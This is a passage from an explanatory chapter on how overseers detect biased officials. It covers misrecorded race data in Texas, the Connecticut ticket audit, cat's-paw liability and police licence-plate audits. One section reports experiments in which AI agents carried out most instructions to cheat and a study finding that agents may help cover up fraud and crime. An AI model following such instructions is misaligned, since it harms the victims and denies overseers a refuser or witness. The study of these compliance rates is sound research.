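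Someone also has to use the records the channel collects. Eteron found that journalists and opposition politicians searched Diavgeia regularly, but that the state's control bodies had not used it systematically. An office that requires its officials to record every decision should therefore decide who will run the gap test and how often.

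## False or empty entries, and checking them against other records

Even when officials must record every decision, the log can be full of errors, because the monitor compares only what they enter. For example, the permit official might refuse a critic's application and record the refusal on time but under the wrong application type. The gap test would find nothing, because no decision is missing from the log. Recording a decision with a false detail is called misrecording.

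In an earlier example, the monitor detected an excess of 8 denials within a year by counting critics' 80 routine applications (honest denial rate 5%) separately from the 20 that conflicted with the zoning plan (80%). But somebody has to say which applications conflict with the plan, and in many offices that is the official. Suppose the 8 wrongful denials all concern routine applications and the official enters them as conflicts. The monitor now sees 72 routine applications and 28 conflicts, so it expects

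72 · 0.05 + 28 · 0.8 = 26 denials.

The official's 28 denials are less than one standard deviation above this baseline, so the monitor doesn't flag them. The finer categories made the monitor more sensitive, but they also added information that the official could falsify.

Checking the false entries against the zoning plan, a map that another department keeps, would expose them, because the eight addresses do not conflict with the plan. Matching an official's entries against a record that someone else keeps is called reconciliation. Here a computer could check every address in seconds.

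An official might instead leave the category blank, or give a reason so general that it fits any case. Blanks are fairly easy to detect if honest officials rarely leave them. If honest officials leave 5% of entries blank, 20 blanks in 100 critics' files is almost seven standard deviations above the expected number. Making the field compulsory removes the blanks, but officials may enter filler text instead, like the vague search reasons that police enter in licence-plate systems.

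### The hit-rate test in Texas

The best evidence that officials misrecord cases to hide bias comes from highway searches. American analysts often look for bias in police searches with the hit-rate test, a form of the outcome test that compares how often searches of different groups find something illegal, such as drugs. If searches of Hispanic drivers succeed less often than searches of White drivers, troopers may be searching Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion. As with bank loans, differences between the groups can make the results misleading. The test also depends on troopers recording drivers' race correctly.

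Until November 2015, Texas troopers recorded drivers' race by their own best judgment, without asking. *Not so black and white* (Luh 2022) examines their searches from 2010 to 2015. The state published search results by race every year, so troopers could know how others might judge them.

Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic and 100 White drivers, and then records 25 of the failed Hispanic searches as searches of White drivers.

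| | Hispanic drivers: finds / searches | White drivers: finds / searches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 25 / 100 (25%) | 40 / 100 (40%) |
| After misrecording | 25 / 75 (33%) | 40 / 125 (32%) |

Each failed search of a Hispanic person that the trooper records as a search of a White person raises the Hispanic success rate and lowers the White one. The gap between the two rates has disappeared from the records, although the trooper has searched the same people and found the same things.

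Misrecording a Hispanic driver after a successful search would lower the Hispanic success rate. It would also be riskier than after a failed search, because the case may go to court, where a judge could notice the wrong entry. After a failed search, usually only the driver looks closely at the ticket. Luh therefore reasons that troopers who want to hide a bias against Hispanic drivers will misrecord their failed searches, and that unbiased troopers have no reason to misrecord anyone.

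To test this, Luh used the names and home addresses in the data to estimate each driver's race independently of the trooper's entry. Luh counted a driver as Hispanic if census data showed at least a 90% chance that someone with that surname was Hispanic and if more than 75% of residents in the driver's ZIP code were Hispanic. An address in a Spanish-speaking country could replace the ZIP code requirement. This method misses many Hispanic drivers and misclassifies some other drivers. But because Luh compared failed searches with successful ones, these errors distort the result only if they are more common in one group than in the other.

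Troopers had recorded about 26% of these drivers under a different race. Much of this may be innocent, since "Hispanic" is an ethnicity and a Hispanic driver can also be White. But troopers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to record these drivers as White after a failed search than after a successful one, a difference of 9% relative to the average rate.

The average effect is modest, but it varied widely between troopers. In the quarter of the force with the most suspicious records, misrecording raised the search success rate for Hispanic drivers by about six percentage points, or 17%. According to Luh, this made these troopers look unbiased on the hit-rate test. The force as a whole still looked biased, since searches succeeded 27.7% of the time for drivers recorded as Hispanic and 38.1% for those recorded as White. Using drivers' estimated races instead widens that gap from about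 10 points to about 15.

The 2.3 points may have an innocent explanation. A trooper who finds drugs probably spends longer with the driver and fills in more forms, and so may record the driver's race correctly more often. Luh found that the troopers with the most suspicious pattern had fewer mismatches overall, which suggests that they weren't simply careless. But this doesn't fully rule out the innocent explanation.

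The method is also far too imprecise to show, without other evidence, that a particular trooper lied. The average trooper's gap between failed and successful searches was about 4 points, but the typical standard error was about 50 points because most troopers searched few Hispanic drivers. An overseer could still use such figures to show that a force has a problem with its records.

### After troopers had to ask

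On November 8, 2015, the television station KXAN reported that Texas troopers were recording large numbers of minority drivers, mostly Hispanic, as White. Their department blamed a computer glitch, but within about two weeks it required troopers to ask drivers their race.

For the most suspicious quarter of troopers, the recorded success rate of Hispanic searches then fell by 10 percentage points relative to unbiased colleagues. This relative fall disappeared when Luh used the estimated races for the years before the change. The rule therefore seems to have corrected these troopers' records without changing whom they searched relative to their colleagues. That still helps an overseer, because no one can act on a bias until it appears in the figures.

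Searches also became more successful for drivers of every race, by roughly 8 points for most groups but only 2 for Black drivers. The new rule may have contributed, but troopers had also gained experience and were under unusual scrutiny, because Sandra Bland had died in jail that year after a trooper stopped her for failing to signal a lane change.

Before the change, misrecording seems to have carried no penalty. Troopers whose records up to 2013 suggested bias did as well in pay and promotion over the next two years as everyone else. After the change, pay grew more slowly for the quarter of troopers with the most suspicious records, but also for troopers whose misrecording had made them look more biased than they were. The result for the most suspicious quarter is no longer statistically significant once Luh corrects for the imprecise estimates, so it is weak evidence that the department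 punished troopers for hiding bias.

A permit office could copy the Texas rule by having applicants choose the category themselves on the form. An official who disagreed would have to change the applicant's entry, and the assistant would log the change. Many changes will be legitimate, because applicants will sometimes choose the wrong category. The overseer would look for officials who change critics' entries more often than other people's.

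### The Connecticut audit

In Texas, the check relied on other details in the trooper's own entry, but Connecticut had a separate database. Connecticut law requires police to report the race of drivers they stop, and the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, a University of Connecticut programme, analyses the reports. A ticket should also appear in the records of the court system's Centralized Infractions Bureau.

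Connecticut State Police learned in 2018 that four troopers had invented tickets, but the agency did not disclose this until Hearst Connecticut Media uncovered the case in 2022, according to News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*. The four had fabricated hundreds of tickets, and CT Mirror reports that they did so to get better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles.

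The project's researchers then searched the court database for matches to 804,063 infraction records that state police had reported between 2014 and 2021. They found no match for 25,966 of them, or 3.2%. An invented ticket would normally have no match because the trooper can enter a driver who doesn't exist, but the courts expect a real person to pay or contest the fine. Officials said no resident had received a fake ticket.

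The researchers distinguished overreported tickets, which are in the racial profiling database but not the court's, from underreported tickets, which are in the court's database but not the racial profiling one. Overreported tickets were more likely to involve White drivers, and underreported tickets were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers, so both errors made the police appear to ticket minority drivers less often than they did.

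A small number of such errors can matter. Suppose troopers ticket 1,000 drivers, of whom 300 are Black or Hispanic. If they also report 50 invented tickets for White drivers and fail to report 50 real tickets for Black or Hispanic drivers, the total remains 1,000 but the minority share falls from 30% to 25%. False entries by some troopers would also distort an internal benchmark by lowering the baseline for their honest colleagues.

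### Errors, lies and intent

A closer look at the records supported the claim of a cover-up for very few officers, if any, although the pattern in the audit fits that explanation. Many people read the audit as proof of one. In WSHU's *Connecticut troopers falsified data on traffic stops reported to racial profiling board*, for example, a representative of the state's American Civil Liberties Union said troopers were trying to hide how many drivers of colour they stopped.

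The researchers found significant discrepancies in the records of 311 troopers, and a stricter test reduced the list to 130. Badge number errors explained the discrepancies for 26 of them. Reviewers fully reconciled the records of another 67 and partly reconciled those of 7. They could not reconcile the records of the remaining 30, which is a good reason to question those troopers but does not show that they lied.

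The governor also appointed a team from the law firm Finn Dixon & Herling, led by a former federal prosecutor, to investigate whether officers had acted on purpose. Its report (Finn Dixon & Herling, 2024) concluded that deliberate falsification by serving officers was "far more limited" than the audit had suggested. Of the 81 serving troopers and constables the audit had flagged, the investigators thought deliberate misconduct unlikely for 74 and referred the other seven to internal affairs. If they were right, about nine in ten of these officers were flagged because of mistakes.

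Many of the mismatches came from careless data entry, dispatchers' errors, and failures of the electronic ticket printers and in-car computers. One person under scrutiny was Andrew Matthews, a former trooper who ran the police union. His badge number appeared on 224 tickets missing from the racial profiling database. Matthews told CT Mirror that his old vehicle had no electronic reporting equipment, so he wrote many tickets by hand and gave the details to dispatchers, who may not have entered them.

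The investigators found no evidence that any officer meant to make the racial figures look better. But they relied on the state police's own reconciliation, so the organisation under investigation supplied much of the evidence that cleared its staff. The finding is also less convincing about missing tickets than about invented ones because, according to CT Mirror, the investigators did not examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the racial profiling database. The omitted stops more often involved Black and Hispanic drivers, and an officer who wanted to hide bias would have had an obvious reason to leave them out.

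Each side felt vindicated. The union called the audit rushed and sloppy. Ken Barone, who led it, said in Connecticut Public's *Auditor says latest report 'confirmed our findings'* (2024) that the investigators agreed with his team that the unmatched records were likely false or inaccurate. The audit did not try to establish intent. Both reports support the conclusion that the racial statistics were unreliable, and a monitor using them would have been wrong whether the troopers were dishonest or careless.

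Officers can also distort the figures for reasons unrelated to race. Internal investigators accused a Hartford police officer of reporting nearly 200 stops that they could not verify. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that the officer admitted falsifying his statistics and said he had not wanted to disappoint his supervisors. An office that rewards officials for closing more files may get false entries in the same way.

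The troopers faced no state charges, according to Insurance Journal's *No State Charges for Connecticut Troopers Cited in False Ticket Data Probe* (2024). Connecticut Public (2024) reported in August that the federal criminal investigation had closed. The internal cases against the seven officers were then in their final review. The project, also known as CTRP3, published a report on the integrity of stop data in April 2024 and its analysis of stops from 2023 and 2024 in June 2026.

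### What reconciliation needs

The second record must be one the official cannot edit. Individual troopers, for example, could not edit the court's database. A permit office might use the cashier's ledger, the zoning map or the land registry. The assistant could also create a second record by classifying each application from its documents before the official opens the file. It would make mistakes, but the official could not change its first classification without leaving a trace.

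Review by someone independent of the official may not be enough if the whole office has something to hide. The state police could explain away discrepancies in their own troopers' records, and a department head might do the same for a subordinate, so an outside body should check a sample of the explanations against the original documents.

The two records also have to cover the same cases. The court's database contains only tickets, so it cannot confirm a stop that ended with a warning. In a permit office, applications from charities might be exempt from fees and so never appear in the cashier's ledger. A program that didn't account for the exemption would report all of those applications as false entries.

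Matching is much easier if both records carry the same identifier. Of the 130 Connecticut troopers on the list, 26 were there wrongly because of badge numbers alone. A permit office could prevent most such errors if the front desk gave each application a number on arrival and every later document repeated it. Without such a number, a program has to match by name, date and address, and a misspelt name can make a case look missing.

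Even with good identifiers, a person has to examine the mismatches before anyone accuses an official. But a review can become a way to delay. Barone told CT Mirror that the state police had several months to respond before the audit came out, but began looking closely at the data only about a month after publication. He doubted the improvements would have happened without it. A sensible compromise would be to give the office a fixed period to explain the mismatches, then publish the totals but withhold names until someone has reviewed each case.

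Checking entries against other records works for facts, such as whether an address lies in a conservation area, but is much less useful for judgments. If an official refuses a critic's roof terrace because the neighbours would lose light, a surveyor can measure the light. If the official writes that the terrace would be out of keeping with the street, no second record can show that the entry is false. The overseer then has to go back to comparing how often the official uses that reason to refuse critics and other applicants.

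### Records held by the people affected

People often have their own records of their dealings with an official. Texas drivers, for example, had their tickets, and Luh reproduces one that lists a driver named Mendez as White. Drivers rarely have a reason to object to such an entry, and a single ticket would reveal little, but someone who collects many tickets can see the pattern.

A permit applicant's receipt and refusal letter show the date and the stated reason, but usually not the category that the monitor uses. The office could print that category on the letter and invite corrections. A critic could then notice that the official had recorded their routine application as a zoning conflict.

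The overseer can also write to applicants directly. Suppose an official has misrecorded the applications of 8 out of 100 critics, and 20 of the 100 reply to the overseer. If those 20 are a random sample, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them has a false entry. The sample is unlikely to be quite random, because angry applicants may reply more often and frightened ones may not reply at all.

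Complaints are a weaker source. Luh found that a trooper whose estimated bias was one standard deviation higher was 25% more likely to have a complaint on file, but only about 6% of troopers in the data had one, so the increase was small in absolute terms. Only 334 of the 1,873 complaints included a badge number, because Texas law generally keeps the employee's identity confidential unless the complaint leads to discipline. An overseer inside the department could use all 1,873 complaints.

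Accounts from the people affected can also show auditors where to look. A community group in Danbury, Connecticut, sent the state project a letter in which Latino residents said police had stopped them repeatedly. The project agreed to examine the city's 2025 stops, according to EL SOL News' *Auditores examinan detenciones de tráfico por posibles casos de perfilamiento racial* (2026). The police chief said he had seen no evidence of discrimination and attributed the increase in stops to a road safety campaign. In 2022, almost 54% of the drivers whom Danbury police stopped were Latino, compared with about 23% of the city's population. The city's population is a poor baseline for its drivers, so this figure is only a reason to investigate. If a driver remembers the date and place of a stop, an auditor can check whether the police recorded it. This would catch unrecorded stops that don't appear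 in the court's database either, such as those that ended with a warning.

Correspondence between agencies can also be used to check their entries. Connecticut requires police to document certain contacts with the federal immigration agency, ICE. According to Connecticut Public's *Reporter's Notebook* (2026), reporters found that departments disagreed about what to record and that some were missing from the database, so they requested the departments' emails with ICE. Nine departments supplied records of contacts, including dozens of requests for information about people ICE was seeking. Four said they had no such records, and Stamford found some but refused to release them.

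The reporters had to trust each department to search its own mailboxes. But the other party to each email also has a copy, so an overseer with access to both agencies could compare the two sets and see which contacts a department had left out.

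## Delegating the decisions to staff

Even a complete and accurate log may contain no evidence against an official if other people decided the cases. The head of a permit team, for example, can have clerks refuse critics' applications. The clerks' names then appear on the denials, and a monitor that scores each person separately finds only a small excess of denials to critics for each clerk.

The simplest method is an explicit order to refuse certain critics. But every clerk who hears the order can repeat it later, and a written order is strong evidence of motive. A hint is safer for the supervisor, who might remark that these applicants cause a lot of trouble, or praise a clerk who turned one down. The clerk may understand the hint but has little to report. With selective assignment, the supervisor says nothing and sends the critics' files to whichever clerk refuses the most applications.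 That clerk may treat everyone alike and not know who the critics are.

### Dividing the excess

In the earlier example, the permit official denied 112 of 400 critics' applications over four years, an excess of 32, or four standard deviations. Suppose that k clerks now share those applications equally. Each clerk's expected excess is 32/k, but the standard deviation falls only to 8/√k, so each clerk's score in standard deviations is

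(32/k) / (8/√k) = 4/√k.

This is the arithmetic of pooling over time, in reverse.

| Clerks | Critics' applications per clerk | Expected excess per clerk | Standard deviation | Score per clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With sixteen clerks, each typically denies 7 critics in four years instead of 5, and the monitor flags only clerks with at least 11 denials. Each clerk has only about a 6% chance of reaching 11. The chance that at least one of the sixteen does is about 65%, but that clerk would have behaved just like the other fifteen. Sixteen honest clerks would produce such a flag about 9% of the time, so an investigator might reasonably attribute the flag to bad luck.

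The monitor can undo the division by adding up the clerks' decisions under their supervisor. The team has decided 400 applications with an excess of 32, which is again four standard deviations. Grouping the decisions by the people harmed, here all the critics who applied to the office, gives the same result if this team handled all their applications. But if three other teams fairly decided another 1,200 applications from critics, the excess of 32 would be only two standard deviations for the whole office.

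### Searching for the right group

It may be unclear which grouping to test. The person behind the denials might be a deputy mayor who influences a few people in several teams, rather than the clerks' formal supervisor. The monitor could try many groupings, such as by team, district or approving manager, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Among 1,000 honest groups, as among 1,000 honest officials, one or two would land at least three standard deviations above the baseline by luck.

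If the overall chance of a false alarm is to stay at 0.13%, as for a single test, each of the 1,000 tests can have only a thousandth of that chance. This raises the flag threshold from 3 standard deviations (104 denials) to about 4.7 (118 denials). The team's typical total of 112 is now below the threshold, and the chance of flagging the team falls from about 83% to 27%. If the abuse continued at the same rate, the score would reach 4.7 after about five and a half years. A monitor that tested the right group from the start would reach its threshold of 3 after a little over two years.

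This correction is somewhat too strict when the groups overlap, because their false alarms tend to occur together. But a thorough search would involve far more than 1,000 groups, since there are about 63 billion ways to pick 16 people from a staff of 40.

An office does better to choose a few groupings before looking at the figures, because an overseer who chooses afterwards has in effect searched every possible grouping. With five groupings, such as the individual, the supervisor, the approving manager, the district and the target group, the threshold rises only to about 3.5, and the monitor would still flag the team about 69% of the time. The groupings should reflect who in the office can influence whom.

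### Sending critics to the harshest clerk

Grouping by supervisor also helps detect selective assignment, but the record of who received which file is much better evidence. Suppose five clerks on a team have equal workloads. Four deny 18% of applications and one denies 28%, so the average is 20%. The team receives 100 applications a year from critics, and under random assignment the harsh clerk would get about 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 4.

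| Critics' files sent to the harsh clerk | Expected denials of critics | Score on denials | Score on assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 22 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 28 | 2 | 20 |

A supervisor who sends 40 of the files to the harsh clerk causes two extra denials a year, and the monitor would need many years to detect this from outcomes. But the assignments are five standard deviations from chance within the first year. Such a pattern can have an innocent explanation, for example if the harsh clerk handles the conservation area and many critics live there. The overseer therefore has to compare files of the same type.

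Checking only individual clerks would give the wrong answer here. The harsh clerk denies critics and other applicants at the same rate, so the assistant would find no bias within that clerk's files. If it compared the clerk with colleagues, it could flag the clerk for a choice the supervisor made.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

Experiments provide evidence that people use delegation in this way. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. A participant can get this result by hiring an agent who shares little, without ordering anyone to be selfish.

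Delegation doesn't always make outcomes harsher. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) also let participants choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps the people who most wanted the money kept the decision to make sure they got it.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured whom people punish for an unfair choice when it can be delegated. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split of 9 each for A and player B and 1 each for the other two. A could also hand the choice to B. Afterwards, one of the other two could spend a point to take away up to seven points from other players.

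When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. Avoiding punishment was a motive for delegating, since 17% of the A players delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. In another version, A could only choose the fair split or delegate, so the unfair split could happen only if A delegated. Even then, A lost 1.53 points and B lost 2.85. The pattern stayed the same over ten rounds, so players did not learn to see through the tactic with practice.

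Unlike a permit clerk, who usually gains nothing directly from refusing a critic, B profited from the unfair split. Still, only about 40% of the B players who received the choice in the main version chose that split. People tend to blame the person who made the final choice, so whoever reviews the monitor's flags may blame the clerk instead of the official who delegated the decision.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on hints, although its participants were instructing machines. In one of its 13 experiments, people saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. They either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program.

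| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without spelling out how to get it. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes it easier to avoid feeling dishonest. A supervisor who tells clerks to "be firm with troublemakers" may benefit from the same vagueness. But the stakes in the experiment were a few cents, and nobody was obviously harmed.

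### Liability for someone else's bias

American law calls this arrangement the cat's paw, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling roasting chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws, and the monkey takes the chestnuts. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose two supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One of them, Janice Mulally, asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". Mulally gave Staub a disciplinary warning under a rule that, according to him, did not exist. Three months later the other supervisor reported that Staub had violated the warning by leaving his desk without telling anyone, though Staub said he had left a voicemail. Linda Buck, who ran human resources and had nothing against reservists, read his file and fired him. A jury awarded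 him $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied entirely on the two supervisors.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor's act is motivated by hostility to military service, is intended to lead to a dismissal or similar measure, and is a proximate cause of that measure, meaning that the link isn't too remote. Buck's own judgment did not break the link. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, an employer could avoid liability for its supervisors' discrimination by having an isolated personnel official review the file and make the decision.

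The ruling has several limits.

- The supervisor must have intended the harm. A biased report that merely happens to lead to a dismissal is not enough.
- An independent investigation doesn't automatically protect the employer, but the employer escapes liability if it proves that it acted for reasons unrelated to the biased report. Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, would also have protected an employer that investigated reasonably and found too little evidence to dispute the report.
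- The Court left open whether an employer is liable for a biased co-worker who isn't a supervisor.
- Staub sued only the hospital, so the ruling makes the employer liable, not the supervisors personally.

*Staub* also concerned a law that protects reservists' jobs, and the biased supervisors in that case influenced a more senior decision-maker. In the permit office, a biased supervisor would influence a junior clerk. The reasoning still seems to apply, since a supervisor who wants a critic's permit refused and gets a clerk to refuse it has both the motive and a causal role, but *Staub* doesn't settle whether it does.

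Suing a city is harder, because under an older Supreme Court decision, Monell v. Department of Social Services, a city isn't liable merely because one of its employees broke the law. Eisenstein describes in *The Fifth Circuit Further Limits How Municipal Employees Can Prove Discrimination* how this affected Odis Jones, the first Black city manager of Hutto, Texas. Jones left under an agreement that gave him a year's pay. Two council members who had campaigned on removing him then lobbied the rest of the council, which voted unanimously to cancel the agreement and demanded the money back. A jury found that the two were motivated by race and had influenced the vote, and awarded Jones $8 million. According to the Fifth Circuit (2025), the city argued that it had acted on its attorney's opinion that the agreement was void or voidable.

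The appeals court reversed the verdict, ruling that cat's-paw liability rests on the same agency principles that Monell excludes for cities. Jones could still have won by showing that a majority of the council was biased, but according to Austin Lawyer, he lacked evidence of four votes motivated by race. This rule has the same weakness as a monitor that scores every clerk separately, because two hostile people can act through colleagues who don't share their motive. Eisenstein thinks the court was wrong and notes that four other federal appeals courts have implied that cat's-paw claims against cities might survive.

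The person who prompted the decision may be personally liable instead. In Sims v. City of Madisonville, a police officer reported his supervisor for misconduct, the supervisor recommended that the chief discipline him, and the chief fired the officer. According to the Fifth Circuit's summary of the case, in an opinion published by FindLaw, the supervisor could be liable if his unlawful conduct was "a link in the causal chain" that led to the dismissal. But he did not have to pay damages, because American officials are immune from them if the law was unclear when they acted.

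These cases can take years just to reach the question of who was behind an act. In February 2023, a police officer in Godley, Texas, arrested council member Jennifer Thompson minutes before a council meeting for allegedly tampering with a government record. Thompson had criticised the mayor and the interim police chief. She sued the city and several officials, and a lower court dismissed the case. In July 2026 the appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Richman (2026), reversed the dismissal of her First Amendment claim, so she can now try to prove retaliation.

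### Witnesses, refusers and AI agents

A supervisor who involves more clerks also takes on more risk. Suppose that each clerk who receives an improper order has a 5% chance of refusing it openly or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^k,

which is 5% for one clerk, 19% for four and 56% for sixteen. Dividing the excess among sixteen clerks therefore lowers each person's score from 4 to 1, but makes it more likely than not that somebody objects.

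The 5% figure is invented, and clerks in one office don't decide independently. A supervisor can choose loyal ones, and people who see their colleagues comply may comply too. Hinting instead of giving orders reduces the supervisor's risk further, and a clerk who receives selectively assigned files may have nothing to report. But outright refusal may be quite common. Köbis and colleagues gave people written instructions to cheat, either on die rolls or on a tax that went to the Red Cross, and paid them to comply. Participants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating. But they lost only a little money by refusing, while a clerk might lose a promotion or a job.

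AI agents complied with about 60% of the same kind of instructions in the tax experiment and about 95% in the die-roll experiment. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than those now in use, so the percentages may no longer hold. But *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found that AI agents may still follow criminal instructions and help cover up fraud and violent crime.

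An obedient agent thus removes two risks of using a human clerk, who might refuse or testify. Using more agents doesn't bring those risks back, because sixteen copies of one model with the same instructions will probably behave much alike, while sixteen clerks may differ in conscience. That uniformity would help if the model reliably refused. In the experiments, the most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade the particular form of cheating. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem for an office that can't list every abuse in advance.

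It is less clear whether an official can shift the blame to a machine. In *Shifting the Blame*, some players could leave the choice to a die, and they lost 2.98 points when it produced the unfair split. That was less than the 4.64 they lost for choosing it themselves, but more than twice what players lost when they delegated to a person. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), by contrast, 149 participants could delegate puzzles that determined someone else's pay. People treated those who failed after relying on an algorithm more leniently than those who failed through their own work, but showed no such leniency to those who had relied on another person. The effect was barely statistically significant, and participants did not delegate significantly more often to the algorithm than to a person. The failures were also honest mistakes, whereas players knew the die's split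 was unfair. An official who blames an AI system for a mistake may therefore be believed more readily than one who knowingly let it treat critics badly.

People don't necessarily disapprove of delegating to AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when the other player had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model as when the decision had been assigned to the model at random.

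A dishonest official who delegates to a machine may leave more evidence than one who delegates to a person, as Köbis and colleagues note. If an AI agent runs on the office system and the office keeps its logs, an overseer can read the official's instruction, which is seldom possible with a remark to a clerk. The monitor should also attribute an agent's decisions to the person who instructed it, so that the official's score stays at four standard deviations however many agents share the work.

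### Records, random assignment and protected reports

To group decisions correctly, the monitor needs to know who could have influenced them. The assistant can record who assigned each file, who changed the draft and who approved the letter, and the personnel office can supply an independent list of who supervised whom. The form could also ask the clerk whether anyone had given instructions about the case. A clerk who received an improper order would then have to name the supervisor or make a false statement, and the supervisor would know this before giving the order. The answers should go straight to the overseer, because few clerks will name a supervisor who can read them. The question would miss most hints and unrecorded conversations, but the monitor could still use the list of supervisors to add up the decisions made by each supervisor's clerks.

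Random case assignment directly counters selective assignment. The assistant can randomly draw a clerk for each application when it arrives, before the supervisor knows who applied. Some files will have to move later because a clerk is ill or knows the applicant. If the log records the original draw and the reason for each change, the overseer can check whether critics' files move more often than others.

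Assigning applications to clerks at random helps protect critics when only some clerks are involved, but not when every clerk follows the order. Suppose that four of the sixteen clerks act on a hint and deny critics at 28%, while the rest remain at 20%. If the supervisor could send all 400 applications from critics to those four, the expected result would be 32 extra denials. Under random assignment, the four decide about 100 of the applications, and the expected number of extra denials falls to 8.

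Reports from staff are the best evidence of an order or a hint, but the case of the officer in Sims shows what can happen to people who make such reports. A report therefore has to reach someone outside the supervisor's control, and the overseer should review any later discipline, transfer or poor appraisal of the person who made it. Even a vague report can help. If a clerk says only that the head of one team seems to dislike critics, the monitor can use that to choose which group to test, and the threshold falls from 4.7 standard deviations back to 3.

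The overseer still has to protect the clerk's identity. If an inspector asks for one team's figures the day after a heated meeting, that team's supervisor can probably guess who complained. Requesting figures for five teams together makes guessing harder. The overseer can still test the suspected team at three standard deviations, because the clerk singled it out before anyone looked at the numbers.

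## Automated auditing of police licence-plate searches

Some American police departments already use software that looks for suspicious patterns in their own officers' behaviour. Flock Safety runs a network of roadside cameras that read the plates of passing cars. An officer can type in a plate and see where the car has been without getting a warrant. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Philadelphia Inquirer reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the network has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users. Some officers have used it to follow former wives and girlfriends. In April 2026, Flock launched a tool called Audit Assistance to help departments find such officers.

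The tool audits database searches, unlike an assistant in a permit office, which deals with decisions about permits or penalties. Although a single refused permit proves little, even one search for an ex-wife's car is improper, so repeated searches are mainly a clue to the officer's purpose.

Most known cases involve private relationships, but a few come closer to a pattern of abuse. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a list of incidents involving automated licence-plate readers compiled by the Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm, includes a case in which several deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against one of them. In Akron, Ohio, an analyst and an officer tracked an activist who had criticised the police, and gave "activist recording" as the reason.

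### What the system records and flags

Every search creates a log entry. *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects these logs, lists the fields, which include the officer's name, the plate, the time, the stated reason and the case number. The system fills in the name and time, but the officer supplies the reason and the case number. Officers therefore control the entries that are supposed to justify their searches, just as the Texas troopers controlled the record of drivers' race.

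Audit Assistance compares searches with the agency's normal activity and flags those that look unusual, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. Flock won't publish the exact criteria because it thinks doing so would help bad actors avoid detection, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The published examples involve single cars and odd hours. To detect an officer who looks up many different critics, an overseer would also need to compare searches by target group, as the permit office's monitor does.

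An agency's usual activity can be a poor baseline, especially in a small department. WFAE's *Tracking Flock use in a small county where former deputy faces* (2026) reported in November that one deputy made 28% of all searches while Macon County, North Carolina, used Flock. If the tool includes that deputy's searches in the average, they raise the baseline for evaluating him. The sheriff's office fired him for misuse, and state investigators are examining the case. But his share of searches alone is weak evidence of misuse, because a department's busiest investigator could have a similar share.

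### One plate under several case numbers

The tool flags, for example, an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*).

Suppose an officer searches for one car 40 times in four months and spreads the searches over 20 real cases, with two under a burglary, two under a hit-and-run, and so on. A supervisor who checks the log case by case sees only ordinary police work. If the tool groups the searches by plate, it finds 40 searches for one car in 20 apparently unrelated cases, which is more suspicious than the same searches would be without the false case numbers.

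There may be an innocent explanation, since a prolific burglar's car could turn up in 20 cases. The supervisor can check by opening the case files, which is a form of reconciliation. If the car belongs to a suspect, at least some of the files should mention it. If none does, the officer needs to explain the searches.

The check should also add up different officers' searches for the same car. In Waukesha County, several deputies searched for one car, so counting each deputy's searches separately would have understated the total.

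### How officers and the company responded to each safeguard

At first, officers could type almost anything as the reason for a search. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers ran 230,000 searches in two years and gave one of three reasons, "cj", "stolen" or "inv", for almost a third of them. According to the Institute for Justice, which is suing the city over its cameras, one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

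In mid-2025 Flock introduced a filter that blocked searches if the stated reason contained certain words, such as words about abortion in states that prohibit sharing data for that purpose. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, reports that officers quickly realised they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Van Pelt (2025), a critic of the company, adds in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock does not log the searches it blocks. If so, the company is discarding useful evidence, because when an officer immediately repeats a blocked search with a different reason, at least one of the two reasons is probably false.

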